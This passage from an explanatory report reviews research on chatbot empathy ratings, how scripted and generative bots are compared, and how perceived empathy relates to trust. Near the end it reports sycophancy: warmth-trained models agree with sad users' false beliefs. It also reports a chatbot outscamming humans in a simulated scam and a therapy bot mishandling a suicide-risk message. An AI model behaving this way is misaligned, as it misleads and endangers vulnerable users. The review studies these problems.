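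An empathy rating alone would not have revealed the loss of authenticity. Before the first experiment, 177 other people watched recordings of the four bots and rated their overall empathy. The neutral version averaged 3.67, the "feeling with" version 4.57, the "feeling for" version 4.45 and the "offering help" version 4.95. The three empathetic versions did not differ significantly from one another, though one of them reduced authenticity only about half as much as the others. A survey item such as "The chatbot's concern seemed genuine" is therefore worth adding to any comparison.

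Seitz's results also suggest an easy change to a script. A line that says "I understand how you feel" could become "Let's work out what to do about the interview." It is an open question whether users respond as poorly when a generative bot claims to understand them. Such a bot can demonstrate some understanding by restating the user's situation accurately, so the claim is less necessary.

### When a generative bot becomes predictable

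Users expect a script to repeat itself. A language model rarely repeats a sentence, but its replies can follow the same plan each time. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that readers preferred AI replies to human ones, then examined how those replies were built. They defined ten tactics that a coder can mark in a text: expressing emotion, encouraging the person (which they call empowerment), validating feelings, giving information, paraphrasing, reappraising the situation, disclosing a similar experience, advising, offering assistance, and asking questions.

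All three models in the first study paraphrased the person's post in at least 97% of their replies, and validated feelings and gave advice in roughly 90% or more. They asked questions in only 1% to 11% of replies and never shared an experience of their own.

The order was predictable too. The table shows the template and two invented replies that follow it, one to the job-seeker from the earlier sections and one to someone who has quarrelled with a sister.

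| Step | Tactics | Reply about the interview | Reply about the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (optional) | Emotional expression | I'm so sorry to hear this. | I'm really sorry this happened. |
| 2 | Paraphrasing and validation, in any order | You feel you blew the interview, and it makes sense that you're upset. | You and your sister argued, and it's natural to feel hurt. |
| 3 (optional) | Emotional expression or empowerment | You clearly care about doing well. | You clearly care about her. |
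| 4 | Advice, information and paraphrasing | It might help to note what you'd do differently. | It might help to give her a few days. |
| 5 | Validation, emotional expression, empowerment or reappraisal | One interview doesn't define you. | One argument doesn't undo a lifetime. |
| 6 | Advice, information and paraphrasing | You could also talk it over with a friend. | You could also write her a short note. |

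Steps 5 and 6 can occur twice, and a reply that stops early still matches if it followed the template up to that point. The template matched 83% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 85% of Llama 3.1's and 90% of Qwen2.5's, and it covered 85% to 92% of the content in those matching replies. It matched only 40% of the replies by hired writers with a background in psychology.

Gueorguieva and colleagues had searched for a template that fitted these replies, so we would expect a good fit. A fairer test used 1,000 other posts and three newer models. The template matched 69% of GPT-4o's replies, 83% of Llama 3.3's and 60% of Qwen3's, but only 6% of popular replies by Reddit users. In 68% of their replies, the Reddit users disclosed an experience of their own, which the template does not include.

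The template allows several tactics in any order within a step, so two replies can fit it and still differ considerably in content. A reader who sees one such reply has no reason to object and may well find it excellent. Someone who confides in the bot every evening sees the pattern repeatedly and may come to hear "it makes sense that you're upset" as a stage in a procedure. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect users to notice the cadence after several interactions, but this is still a prediction because they tested single replies to single posts. A bot that remembers its user, or has instructions to ask questions and keep replies short, might depart from the template.

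A program that checks for repeated words, like the novelty score in the self-attachment coach, would not detect this kind of repetition. A team could instead have a coder or a language model label the tactics in, say, the first 30 replies each user receives, then count how many follow the same order. Comparing users' ratings after the first conversation and after several weeks would show whether the repetition bothers them. Users need to have had the same number of conversations with each bot before the later rating, because otherwise the study would compare a familiar script with a generative bot that is still new to them.

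### Showing the bot's "thoughts"

Users can rate a reply differently depending on what appears beside it. Schmidmaier and colleagues built a chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini that generated an ordinary reply and an "inner thought" of about five words, such as "Feeling betrayed can be isolating," for every user message. All 188 participants talked with it for about ten minutes about a difficult situation with another person. The chatbot generated thoughts for everyone, but only half of the participants, chosen at random, saw them. Both groups therefore got replies produced in the same way.

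The median PETS score was 74.0 out of 100 when users could see the thoughts and 64.5 when they could not. This 9.5-point difference is the 14.7% increase mentioned earlier. The standardised difference is about 0.35, between small and medium, and Schmidmaier and colleagues call the practical effect modest. Users did not write more or longer messages when they could see the thoughts.

They also did not ask whether users found the thoughts authentic. Some displayed texts claimed feelings, such as "That makes me feel frustrated", and Seitz's results suggest such claims might put some people off. A ten-minute chat is also too short to show whether the display becomes less appealing over time.

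Cox and colleagues tested the "thinking" notes that commercial chatbots now show before an answer and found that a supportive note and an expert note raised different parts of the PETS score. The instructions for generating the advice were identical in every group, so the difference came from the notes. The total PETS score was 56 with the supportive note and 46 without any note. The five-second pause that came with each note probably does not explain the supportive note's higher emotional scores, because the expert note had the same pause and hardly raised them.

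The supportive note made one participant feel that the bot "took time to answer me mindfully". But it also raised expectations that the plain advice did not meet, and one participant complained of having been promised a more empathetic and personal answer. Others called the note patronising or said that it "felt fake".

A scripted bot could show thinking notes just as easily, since they don't affect the reply. If only the generative bot displays its thinking, as many commercial ones do by default, researchers comparing the two will attribute an advantage to the language model that comes from the interface.

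### Traits that go with high ratings

Which qualities of a bot lead users to call it empathetic in the first place? Lee, Shin and Yoo (2026), in *Empathy in action*, began by asking 166 chatbot users in the United States and South Korea, in 2023, about times when a bot had seemed to empathise with them. They sorted the answers into four traits:

- **Active listening:** the bot attends to what the user says and remembers it.
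- **Personalisation:** it fits its help to the user's needs.
- **Emotional expressivity:** it conveys emotions in words.
- **Persona attractiveness:** its character is appealing.

They then surveyed 200 South Korean users about a chatbot they already used, most often ChatGPT. Users rated the chatbot on the four traits and on four aspects of empathy: taking the user's perspective, responding imaginatively, showing concern, and becoming distressed under pressure. A high distress rating is unfavorable because it means the bot seems unstable or upset. In the table, a coefficient of 0.40 means users who rated the trait one standard deviation higher rated that aspect of empathy 0.40 standard deviations higher, with the other traits in the analysis held equal. A dash marks a link the researchers did not test.

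| Trait | Perspective-taking | Imagination | Concern | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.33 | – |
| Personalisation | 0.40 | – | 0.30 | −0.17 |
| Emotional expressivity | 0.22 | 0.25 | – | 0.47 |
| Persona attractiveness | – | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Users who saw more listening and personalisation in a bot also tended to see it as understanding and caring. Those who saw more expressive language and a more attractive persona tended to give it some favourable ratings too, but they also tended to see it as more distressed. Lee and colleagues conclude that making a bot more human does not always improve it.

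The coefficients come from a single survey and don't show that changing a trait would change the rating. Some are high partly because the questions overlap. The active listening items include whether the bot "seemed to understand my emotions well", and the perspective-taking items include whether it seemed to understand the user's needs. Similarly, a bot has to express emotion before anyone can see it as distressed.

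The traits are more useful for deciding what a comparison should vary. A writer can give a scripted bot plenty of emotional language and an appealing character, but its flowchart limits how well it can listen and adapt. If the generative bot also has the more charming persona, researchers can't tell from a higher rating whether users valued its listening or its charm. Both bots should therefore have the same persona, but their listening and personalisation should be free to differ, because these are much of what the language model is supposed to add.

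### The topic, the user and the culture

People rate a bot as more empathetic when they bring it something emotional. Cox and colleagues had every participant discuss, in random order, a habit such as going to bed late and a situation that had caused difficult feelings. Ratings of emotional responsiveness averaged 45 for the difficult situations and 37 for the habits, while ratings of understanding and trust hardly differed. One participant explained that a habit "didn't necessitate deep emotional support". In Schmidmaier and colleagues' experiment, people who called their topic emotionally challenging gave a median score of 72.4, compared with 62.5 for the rest. Participants chose their own topics, so other differences between the two groups could have contributed.

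Schmidmaier and colleagues found that scores differed between groups of users. The median score was 73.8 among women and 65.3 among men. It was 79.5 among people who often used digital tools for their mental health and 68.3 among those who seldom did. Past anxiety or depression and frequency of AI assistant use made no significant difference. The gaps for gender and use of mental health tools are about as large as the effect of displaying the bot's thoughts. A team that tests its scripted bot on newcomers and its generative bot on regular users of wellbeing apps could find a ten-point difference between two equally good bots.

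Attitudes to AI may also matter, and researchers can record them with a short question before the conversation. *Beyond the Assigned Label* (Ebrahimi, Weisker and colleagues, 2026) considers users' acceptance of AI and the disclosure label as possible influences on how 187 people experienced mental health chatbots. In Seitz's first two experiments, general attitude to health chatbots was related to warmth, authenticity and trust, but the main pattern remained after controlling for it.

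There is less evidence on culture. Lee and colleagues noticed no major difference between the American and South Korean answers in their first survey, but they tested their model only in South Korea. The results from the Chinese version of PETS are another reason not to compare raw scores across countries.

Culture also affects what counts as an empathetic remark. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that human writers occasionally used religious phrases such as "Praying for you" or endearments such as "honey", which some readers would find comforting and others intrusive. They dropped these phrases from their list of tactics because the phrases were rare. Most of their hired writers came from North America and Europe. A language model may adapt to such preferences better than one fixed script. In *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques*, which did not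 measure empathy, raters found AI-adapted therapy texts more culturally relevant than a human psychologist's versions, though no more acceptable.

### What to hold constant

Random assignment balances differences between users on average, but it can't correct a difference built into the bots or how they are presented. The checklist covers both.

| Influence | Keep the same for both bots | Record |
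|---|---|---|
| Belief about the author | Describe each as "a chatbot" | Users' guess about the type of bot, asked after the rating |
| Persona | Name, picture and general character | How appealing users find the character |
| Claims of feeling | Number of lines such as "I'm sorry" or "I understand", unless they are what the study tests | A separate rating of how genuine the concern seemed |
| Length and delay | Similar reply lengths and waiting times | Words per reply and seconds before it appears |
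| Displayed thoughts | Show the same kind of note in both, or none | Comments on whether the display seemed helpful or fake |
| Repetition | Number of conversations before each rating | Order of tactics in successive replies; ratings early and late |
| Topic | The same task, or the same mix of topics | How emotionally difficult the user found the topic |
| Users | Source of recruitment, with random assignment to bots | Gender, use of mental health apps, experience with therapy, attitude to AI |
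| Language and culture | Language of the bot and the questionnaire | Country and first language |

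## What a low empathy rating means for trust

Only 20% of users agreed that the first self-attachment coach displayed empathy. A common argument is that people who find a bot cold will trust it less, meaning they'll be less willing to rely on it or confide in it, and will also tell it less and abandon it sooner. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because any of them could be true without the others. Someone might distrust a bot's advice but keep using it to vent, or might confide in a cold bot because it can't gossip.

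### Early experiments with caring agents

Brave, Nass and Hutchinson (2005) supported the argument with an experiment in *Computers that care*. Each of the 96 participants interacted with one version of an embodied agent, a program with a visible character. Some versions expressed empathy for the user, and some expressed emotion about the agent itself. Participants found the empathic agents more likeable and trustworthy, and felt more cared for and supported by them. Emotion about the agent itself had no such effect, so emotional display alone did not explain the result.

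Users can rate an agent as trustworthy without relying on it. The experiment also tested the effect of adding empathic emotion, so it doesn't show whether a low empathy rating predicts distrust. Users may rate a bot low for empathy simply because they never expected empathy from it.

An early study by Bickmore and Picard gives some support to the claim about abandonment. In it, 60 people used a computer agent daily for a month, and half had an agent that showed caring behaviour. At the end, this half rated their agent as more caring than the other half did and were more willing to continue working with it. The study measured what people said they would do, but it lasted much longer than most chatbot experiments.

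### Warmth, empathy and competence

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of warmth, empathy and competence. The 115 participants, whose average age was 21, had more than 2,000 short exchanges with Gemini 2.0, a Google language model. Each person discussed biology, US history, healthy living or relationships.

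Hidden instructions varied the model's warmth and competence for 58 people, and its affective empathy (sharing feelings) and cognitive empathy (understanding them) for the other 57. Each quality was set to a minimal, medium or maximal level. Everyone tried all nine combinations for two exchanges each and rated every combination from 1 to 7. The table shows how much the ratings rose when the instructions went from minimal to maximal. A dash means no significant change.

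| Quality varied | Perceived warmth | Perceived affective empathy | Perceived cognitive empathy | Perceived competence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 2.83 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Competence | 0.86 | 0.45 | 1.02 | 2.97 | 2.31 |
| Affective empathy | 1.31 | 0.90 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.32 | – | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did. The warmth instructions changed perceived warmth about as much as the competence instructions changed perceived competence, so weaker warmth instructions can't explain the difference.

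The two rows on empathy fit least well with a simple link between empathy and trust. Instructions to share the user's feelings made the bot seem warmer and more empathetic but did not increase trust. Instructions to understand the user raised trust, but they mainly made the bot seem more competent and hardly changed how empathetic it seemed.

A rough calculation suggests that perceived competence could account for the whole gain in trust from cognitive empathy. In the competence row, each extra point of perceived competence came with 2.31 / 2.97 ≈ 0.78 points of trust. At that rate, the 0.80-point rise in perceived competence from cognitive empathy would add about 0.62 points of trust, more than the actual gain of 0.50. Warmth raised perceived competence by 0.40 points, which would add only about 0.40 × 0.78 ≈ 0.31 points of trust, half of the actual gain of 0.60. Warmth therefore probably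 also increases trust independently of perceived competence.

Nearly all the gains from warmth and cognitive empathy came between the minimal and medium levels. If the same is true of scripts, a bot that already has some sympathetic lines will gain little trust from more of them. But participants judged each version after only two exchanges, and the study excluded people who reported a psychiatric disorder. Trust may develop differently when someone in distress uses a bot for weeks.

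### A survey model of trust

*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,343 people in the United States and six European countries who had used AI chatbots for emotional support. They were surveyed once, in November 2025. The researchers analysed the answers with a structural equation model. In this method, researchers draw arrows between the qualities they have measured, and software estimates the strength of each arrow.

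The researchers had planned to score cognitive empathy, affective empathy and human-likeness separately. But users' answers on the three were so closely correlated that the researchers merged them into one score, "humanlikeness". The model therefore has no coefficient for empathy alone.

The table shows the estimated links in standard deviations, with the other three qualities held equal.

| Quality as users rated it | Link to trust | Link to perceived benefits |
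|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.486 | 0.138 |
| Personalisation | 0.261 | 0.312 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.153 | 0.263 |
| Bias | −0.111 | −0.297 |

Privacy had about three times as strong a link to trust as humanlikeness did. Trust in turn had a link of 0.348 to how often people said they used the bot, and perceived benefits had one of 0.476. Multiplying the coefficients along each route shows how humanlikeness relates to use:

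through trust: 0.153 × 0.348 ≈ 0.05

through perceived benefits: 0.263 × 0.476 ≈ 0.13

If the model is right, people use a humanlike bot more often mainly because they find it helpful, and to a lesser extent because they trust it.

The link between humanlikeness and trust also varied between groups. It was 0.30 in Britain and the United States, but close to zero in Spain and Italy (0.04) and among people aged 45 or over (0.03).

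### Why one questionnaire can't show that empathy causes trust

People who like a bot tend to rate it highly on everything. Suppose general liking correlates at 0.7 with users' empathy ratings and at 0.7 with their trust ratings, and nothing else connects the two. Empathy and trust ratings will still correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the empathy questionnaire is PETS, which has an item about trust, the correlation will be higher.

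Trust could also raise empathy ratings. A user who trusts a bot tells it more, and the extra detail helps the bot give replies that seem understanding. The arrows in a structural equation model come from the researchers' theory, and a good fit doesn't prove that they point in the right direction. A third quality, such as competence, could instead raise both trust and empathy ratings.

Amat-Lefort and colleagues' analysis also leaves out the 3,298 respondents who had never used AI for emotional support. Some of them may have avoided it because they distrusted it, so the analysis may miss the people for whom distrust matters most.

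Randomly assigning people to a warmer or colder bot shows how the change in wording affects trust, but it doesn't prove that perceived empathy produced the effect. An instruction meant to change empathy can change perceived competence more, as the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues illustrates.

### Less trust with no less empathy

Users can also trust a chatbot less than an alternative that seems no more empathetic. *The Illusion of Empathy: Why Users Distrust GPT-4 Chatbots for Mental Health Screenings* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 149 people to answer standard questions about depression and anxiety either in a chat with Elli, an empathetic bot based on GPT-4, or on a plain form.

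People trusted Elli less than the form, by 0.49 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.16 to 0.82). Empathy ratings for the two did not differ significantly. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, empathy did not explain the gap in trust.

The paper suggests that emotional authenticity may matter more than simulated empathy. Participants mentioned discomfort with artificial empathy and the lack of a human presence, which partly supports this. But people may also trust a form because it is familiar, or because they don't wonder how their answers will be interpreted.

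With about 75 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in empathy. It also can't show what happens when a bot seems more empathetic than a form, because Elli did not.

The label "chatbot" alone can have a similar effect. Ryan Raimi of the University of Texas at Dallas and colleagues showed nearly 2,000 people the same few text messages between a therapist and a client with depression. According to TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental*, they told some participants that the therapist was human and others that it was a chatbot. Those in the chatbot groups found the messages more judgmental, meaning that the bot rushed to judgment without fully grasping the problem. This impression made people less willing to use the service, disclose information or follow its recommendations.

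This fits the argument that people tell less to a bot that doesn't seem to understand them. But the wording was identical, so the experiment doesn't show that warmer wording would have helped. The participants were also judging someone else's conversation, and onlookers can judge a conversation differently from users.

Raimi advises developers to remove lines such as "I know how you feel", because the bot does not know. This fits Seitz's finding that claims to feel something made health bots seem less authentic. Raimi suggests that the bot instead admit it hasn't had the user's experience, then offer a solution based on what other people have gone through. Raimi says the approach is still at an early stage, and offering a solution early could backfire if it gives the same impression of rushing to judgment. With the job-seeker from the earlier sections, it might be better to follow the admission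 with a question: "I've never had an interview, but this one is clearly still on your mind. What happened?"

### Strong bonds with a scripted bot

A scripted bot can score well on measures of its relationship with users. In *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 36,070 users of Woebot, a chatbot whose words were supplied by human writers. Within five days of starting, these users gave it an average bond score of 3.84 out of 5. Published studies had found averages of 4.0 for individual cognitive behavioural therapy with a human and 3.8 for group therapy.

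This comparison doesn't fully support the title. Of 177,212 eligible users, only 20% answered the questions in time, and people who like a bot are probably more willing to answer. If the other 80% had given an average rating of 3.0, the average for all users would have been only about 3.2. Woebot also asked the questions in its own chat, so some users may have rated it higher to be polite.

The human benchmarks came from different people, who answered after two to eight weeks of therapy. The group therapy figure came from a trial of treatment for chronic tinnitus, or ringing in the ears. All five authors worked for Woebot Health.

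The bond score isn't a direct measure of trust either. Users rate four items for it: whether Woebot likes them, appreciates them, cares about them, and shares a mutual respect with them. Mutual respect scored highest, at 4.20. Users were much less positive about their progress, with an average of 2.53 for being clearer about how they might change.

Still, tens of thousands of people reported a fairly strong bond with Woebot, a scripted bot. Darcy and colleagues speculate that its empathetic lines and its openness about being a robot both helped. If so, users may not need a bot to seem human to bond with it.

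### Disclosure and continued use

Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 chatbot users, and almost all said they shared more when they perceived empathy. One told a chatbot about grieving for a father. The bot remembered earlier conversations and said the user's feelings made sense. Participants opened up mainly in response to such signs of understanding and support.

Some participants found it easier to talk because the bot had no feelings. One felt less embarrassed telling personal things to a program without "genuine empathy". But another would have talked less about trauma if the bot had seemed fake or robotic. A few objected when a bot offered sympathy after failing at a task. They found it manipulative that the bot responded to their irritation and ignored the error, and one said that this made them less open.

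These accounts suggest that perceived understanding encourages disclosure, but they can't establish it. The interviews relied on memory, and disclosure may also have led to perceived empathy, because a bot has more to respond to when people have already told it a lot.

The screening experiment partly tests whether distrust makes people withhold information. If people had hidden symptoms because they distrusted Elli, the chatbot group should have reported milder depression and anxiety than the group that used the form, but severity did not differ significantly. A moderate loss of trust may therefore do little harm when people answer set questions, though it could matter more when they have to decide for themselves what to reveal.

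Evidence on continued use is mixed. The caring agent in the month-long study made people more willing to continue, but the supportive "thinking" note tested by Cox and colleagues raised empathy ratings without significantly increasing users' wish to talk to the bot again.

People may also keep using a bot they don't trust, so return visits are not good evidence of trust. In Amat-Lefort and colleagues' survey, trust had no significant link to use among people aged 45 or over, or among those without a college degree. In both groups, perceived benefits were strongly linked to use.

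### Trust that a bot doesn't deserve

Trust is warranted only if the bot is reliable, and sympathetic wording is poor evidence of reliability. Researchers at Stanford describe a therapy bot that received a message about losing a job, followed by a question that suggested a risk of suicide. The bot expressed sympathy for the loss and then answered the question as if it were an ordinary request for facts.

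Empathy can also give a false impression of privacy. A few of Cao and colleagues' participants assumed that developers of empathetic bots would take more care of personal information. One expected this of Flourish, a wellbeing app, but not of ChatGPT. Most participants took no steps to protect their privacy during empathetic conversations. They asked for protections such as passwords, automatic deletion and independent checks that companies delete what they promise to, none of which depend on how warm a bot sounds.

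People found false health information more credible when an AI assistant was more conversational, according to an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. McVerry (2026) describes the experiment in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The assistant gave 477 people false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. A warning icon did not reduce their trust, but trust was lower among people who clicked a button to check the evidence.

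More trust can also make users easier to exploit. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) reports on a simulated investment scam in which people trusted the chatbot more than a human scammer and were more likely to do what it asked.

### Whether warmth makes a bot less accurate

Besides encouraging unwarranted trust, making a language model warmer may reduce its accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote the replies in real chatbot conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same, and trained five models from 2024 on the rewritten conversations. They compared the warm models with the originals on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

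The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and to 11 points when they stated a false belief. In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one says it is sorry and agrees. This sycophancy, or agreeing with users regardless of the facts, is a risk for support bots because their users will often be sad and mistaken.

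Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that the training process itself did not cause the warm models' extra errors. A 2025 version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, gives results for two models that were instructed to be warm but not trained to be. The effect was less consistent, but errors rose by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

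*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes this explanation. The researchers trained three models on nearly 16,000 conversations, using either the original replies or warm versions of them. Training on the original replies often reduced accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. For example, a small Llama model's accuracy on common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either version. Its accuracy on maths problems fell from 39% to 25% with the original replies, but not with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that models lose accuracy mainly because the training conversations differ from the test questions.

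Their other results suggest that warmth still matters. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, without extra training, its score on general knowledge questions fell from 73% to 62%. An instruction to be warm about feelings but direct about facts avoided this drop. They also trained three models on data closer to the tests. Training for uniform warmth lowered all three models' scores for honesty under pressure, by 9 to 23 points. When the training data adapted the tone to each task, two models lost 6 and 8 points and the third gained 20.

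The two teams disagree about the main cause, but both found that uniform warmth can make a model less reliable. The size of the effect depends on the model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested agreeable personas in 13 open-weight models and found that some became much more sycophantic while others did not. None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026, so chatbot developers need to test the model they plan to use.

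A script can avoid this problem, because its writer can put a sympathetic sentence before a medical fact without changing the fact. But users may still trust the warmer script more than they should. The rebuilt self-attachment coach, for example, seemed empathetic to most users but could not recognise mentions of self-harm.

### Deciding whether to fix a low rating

A low empathy rating matters most when the bot's purpose is support. Someone who turns to a bot while grieving and feels misunderstood has not received what they came for, whether or not they trust it. Most of Cao and colleagues' participants wanted little empathy when looking for facts or trying to finish a task. A low rating is therefore acceptable for a bot that books appointments if people find it competent and manage to book.

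How much users have to reveal also matters. A screening bot needs honest answers about subjects such as alcohol and suicidal thoughts, so its makers should check whether users skip those questions more often than they do on a form. If a bot needs only the user's mood and choice of exercise, making people feel safe enough to describe a trauma exposes their private information without improving the service.

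Before trying to raise trust, the team should find out whether the bot deserves it. If the bot is generative, they should ask it factual questions neutrally, then repeat them with expressions of sadness and with false beliefs added. Whether the bot is scripted or generative, they should also test it with crisis messages and review who can read the conversations.

Clinicians can find problems that users miss. *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports a 2023 study by Moylan and Doherty in which eight mental health professionals tried Wysa and the companion bot Replika with scenarios from their own work. They gave both bots medium to low trust scores, criticised generic care, and warned of harmful replies and dependence. Eight people are too few to establish how safe a bot is, but they can identify replies that need attention.

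The right response to a low rating depends on what else the team finds:

| Bot with a low empathy rating | Other findings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment booking | Users complete their bookings and find the bot competent | Leave the wording alone |
| Mental health screening | Users skip sensitive questions more often than on a form | Test new wording, or use the form |
| Therapy exercises | Advice is sound, but users feel misread and leave early | Improve how the bot handles what users say before adding sympathy |
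| Emotional support | The bot agrees with false beliefs or mishandles crisis messages | Fix these faults before trying to raise trust |

When a team makes a bot warmer, it should check whether people trust the right replies. It can randomly assign users to the old or new version, include some harmless errors that it corrects afterwards, and record which replies users accept. Suppose users of the old version accept 60% of correct replies and 30% of wrong ones, while users of the new version accept 75% and 45%. Both rates have risen by 15 points, so users trust the bot more but are no better at telling good advice from bad. If acceptance of wrong replies had stayed at 30%, the extra trust would have gone only to correct replies.
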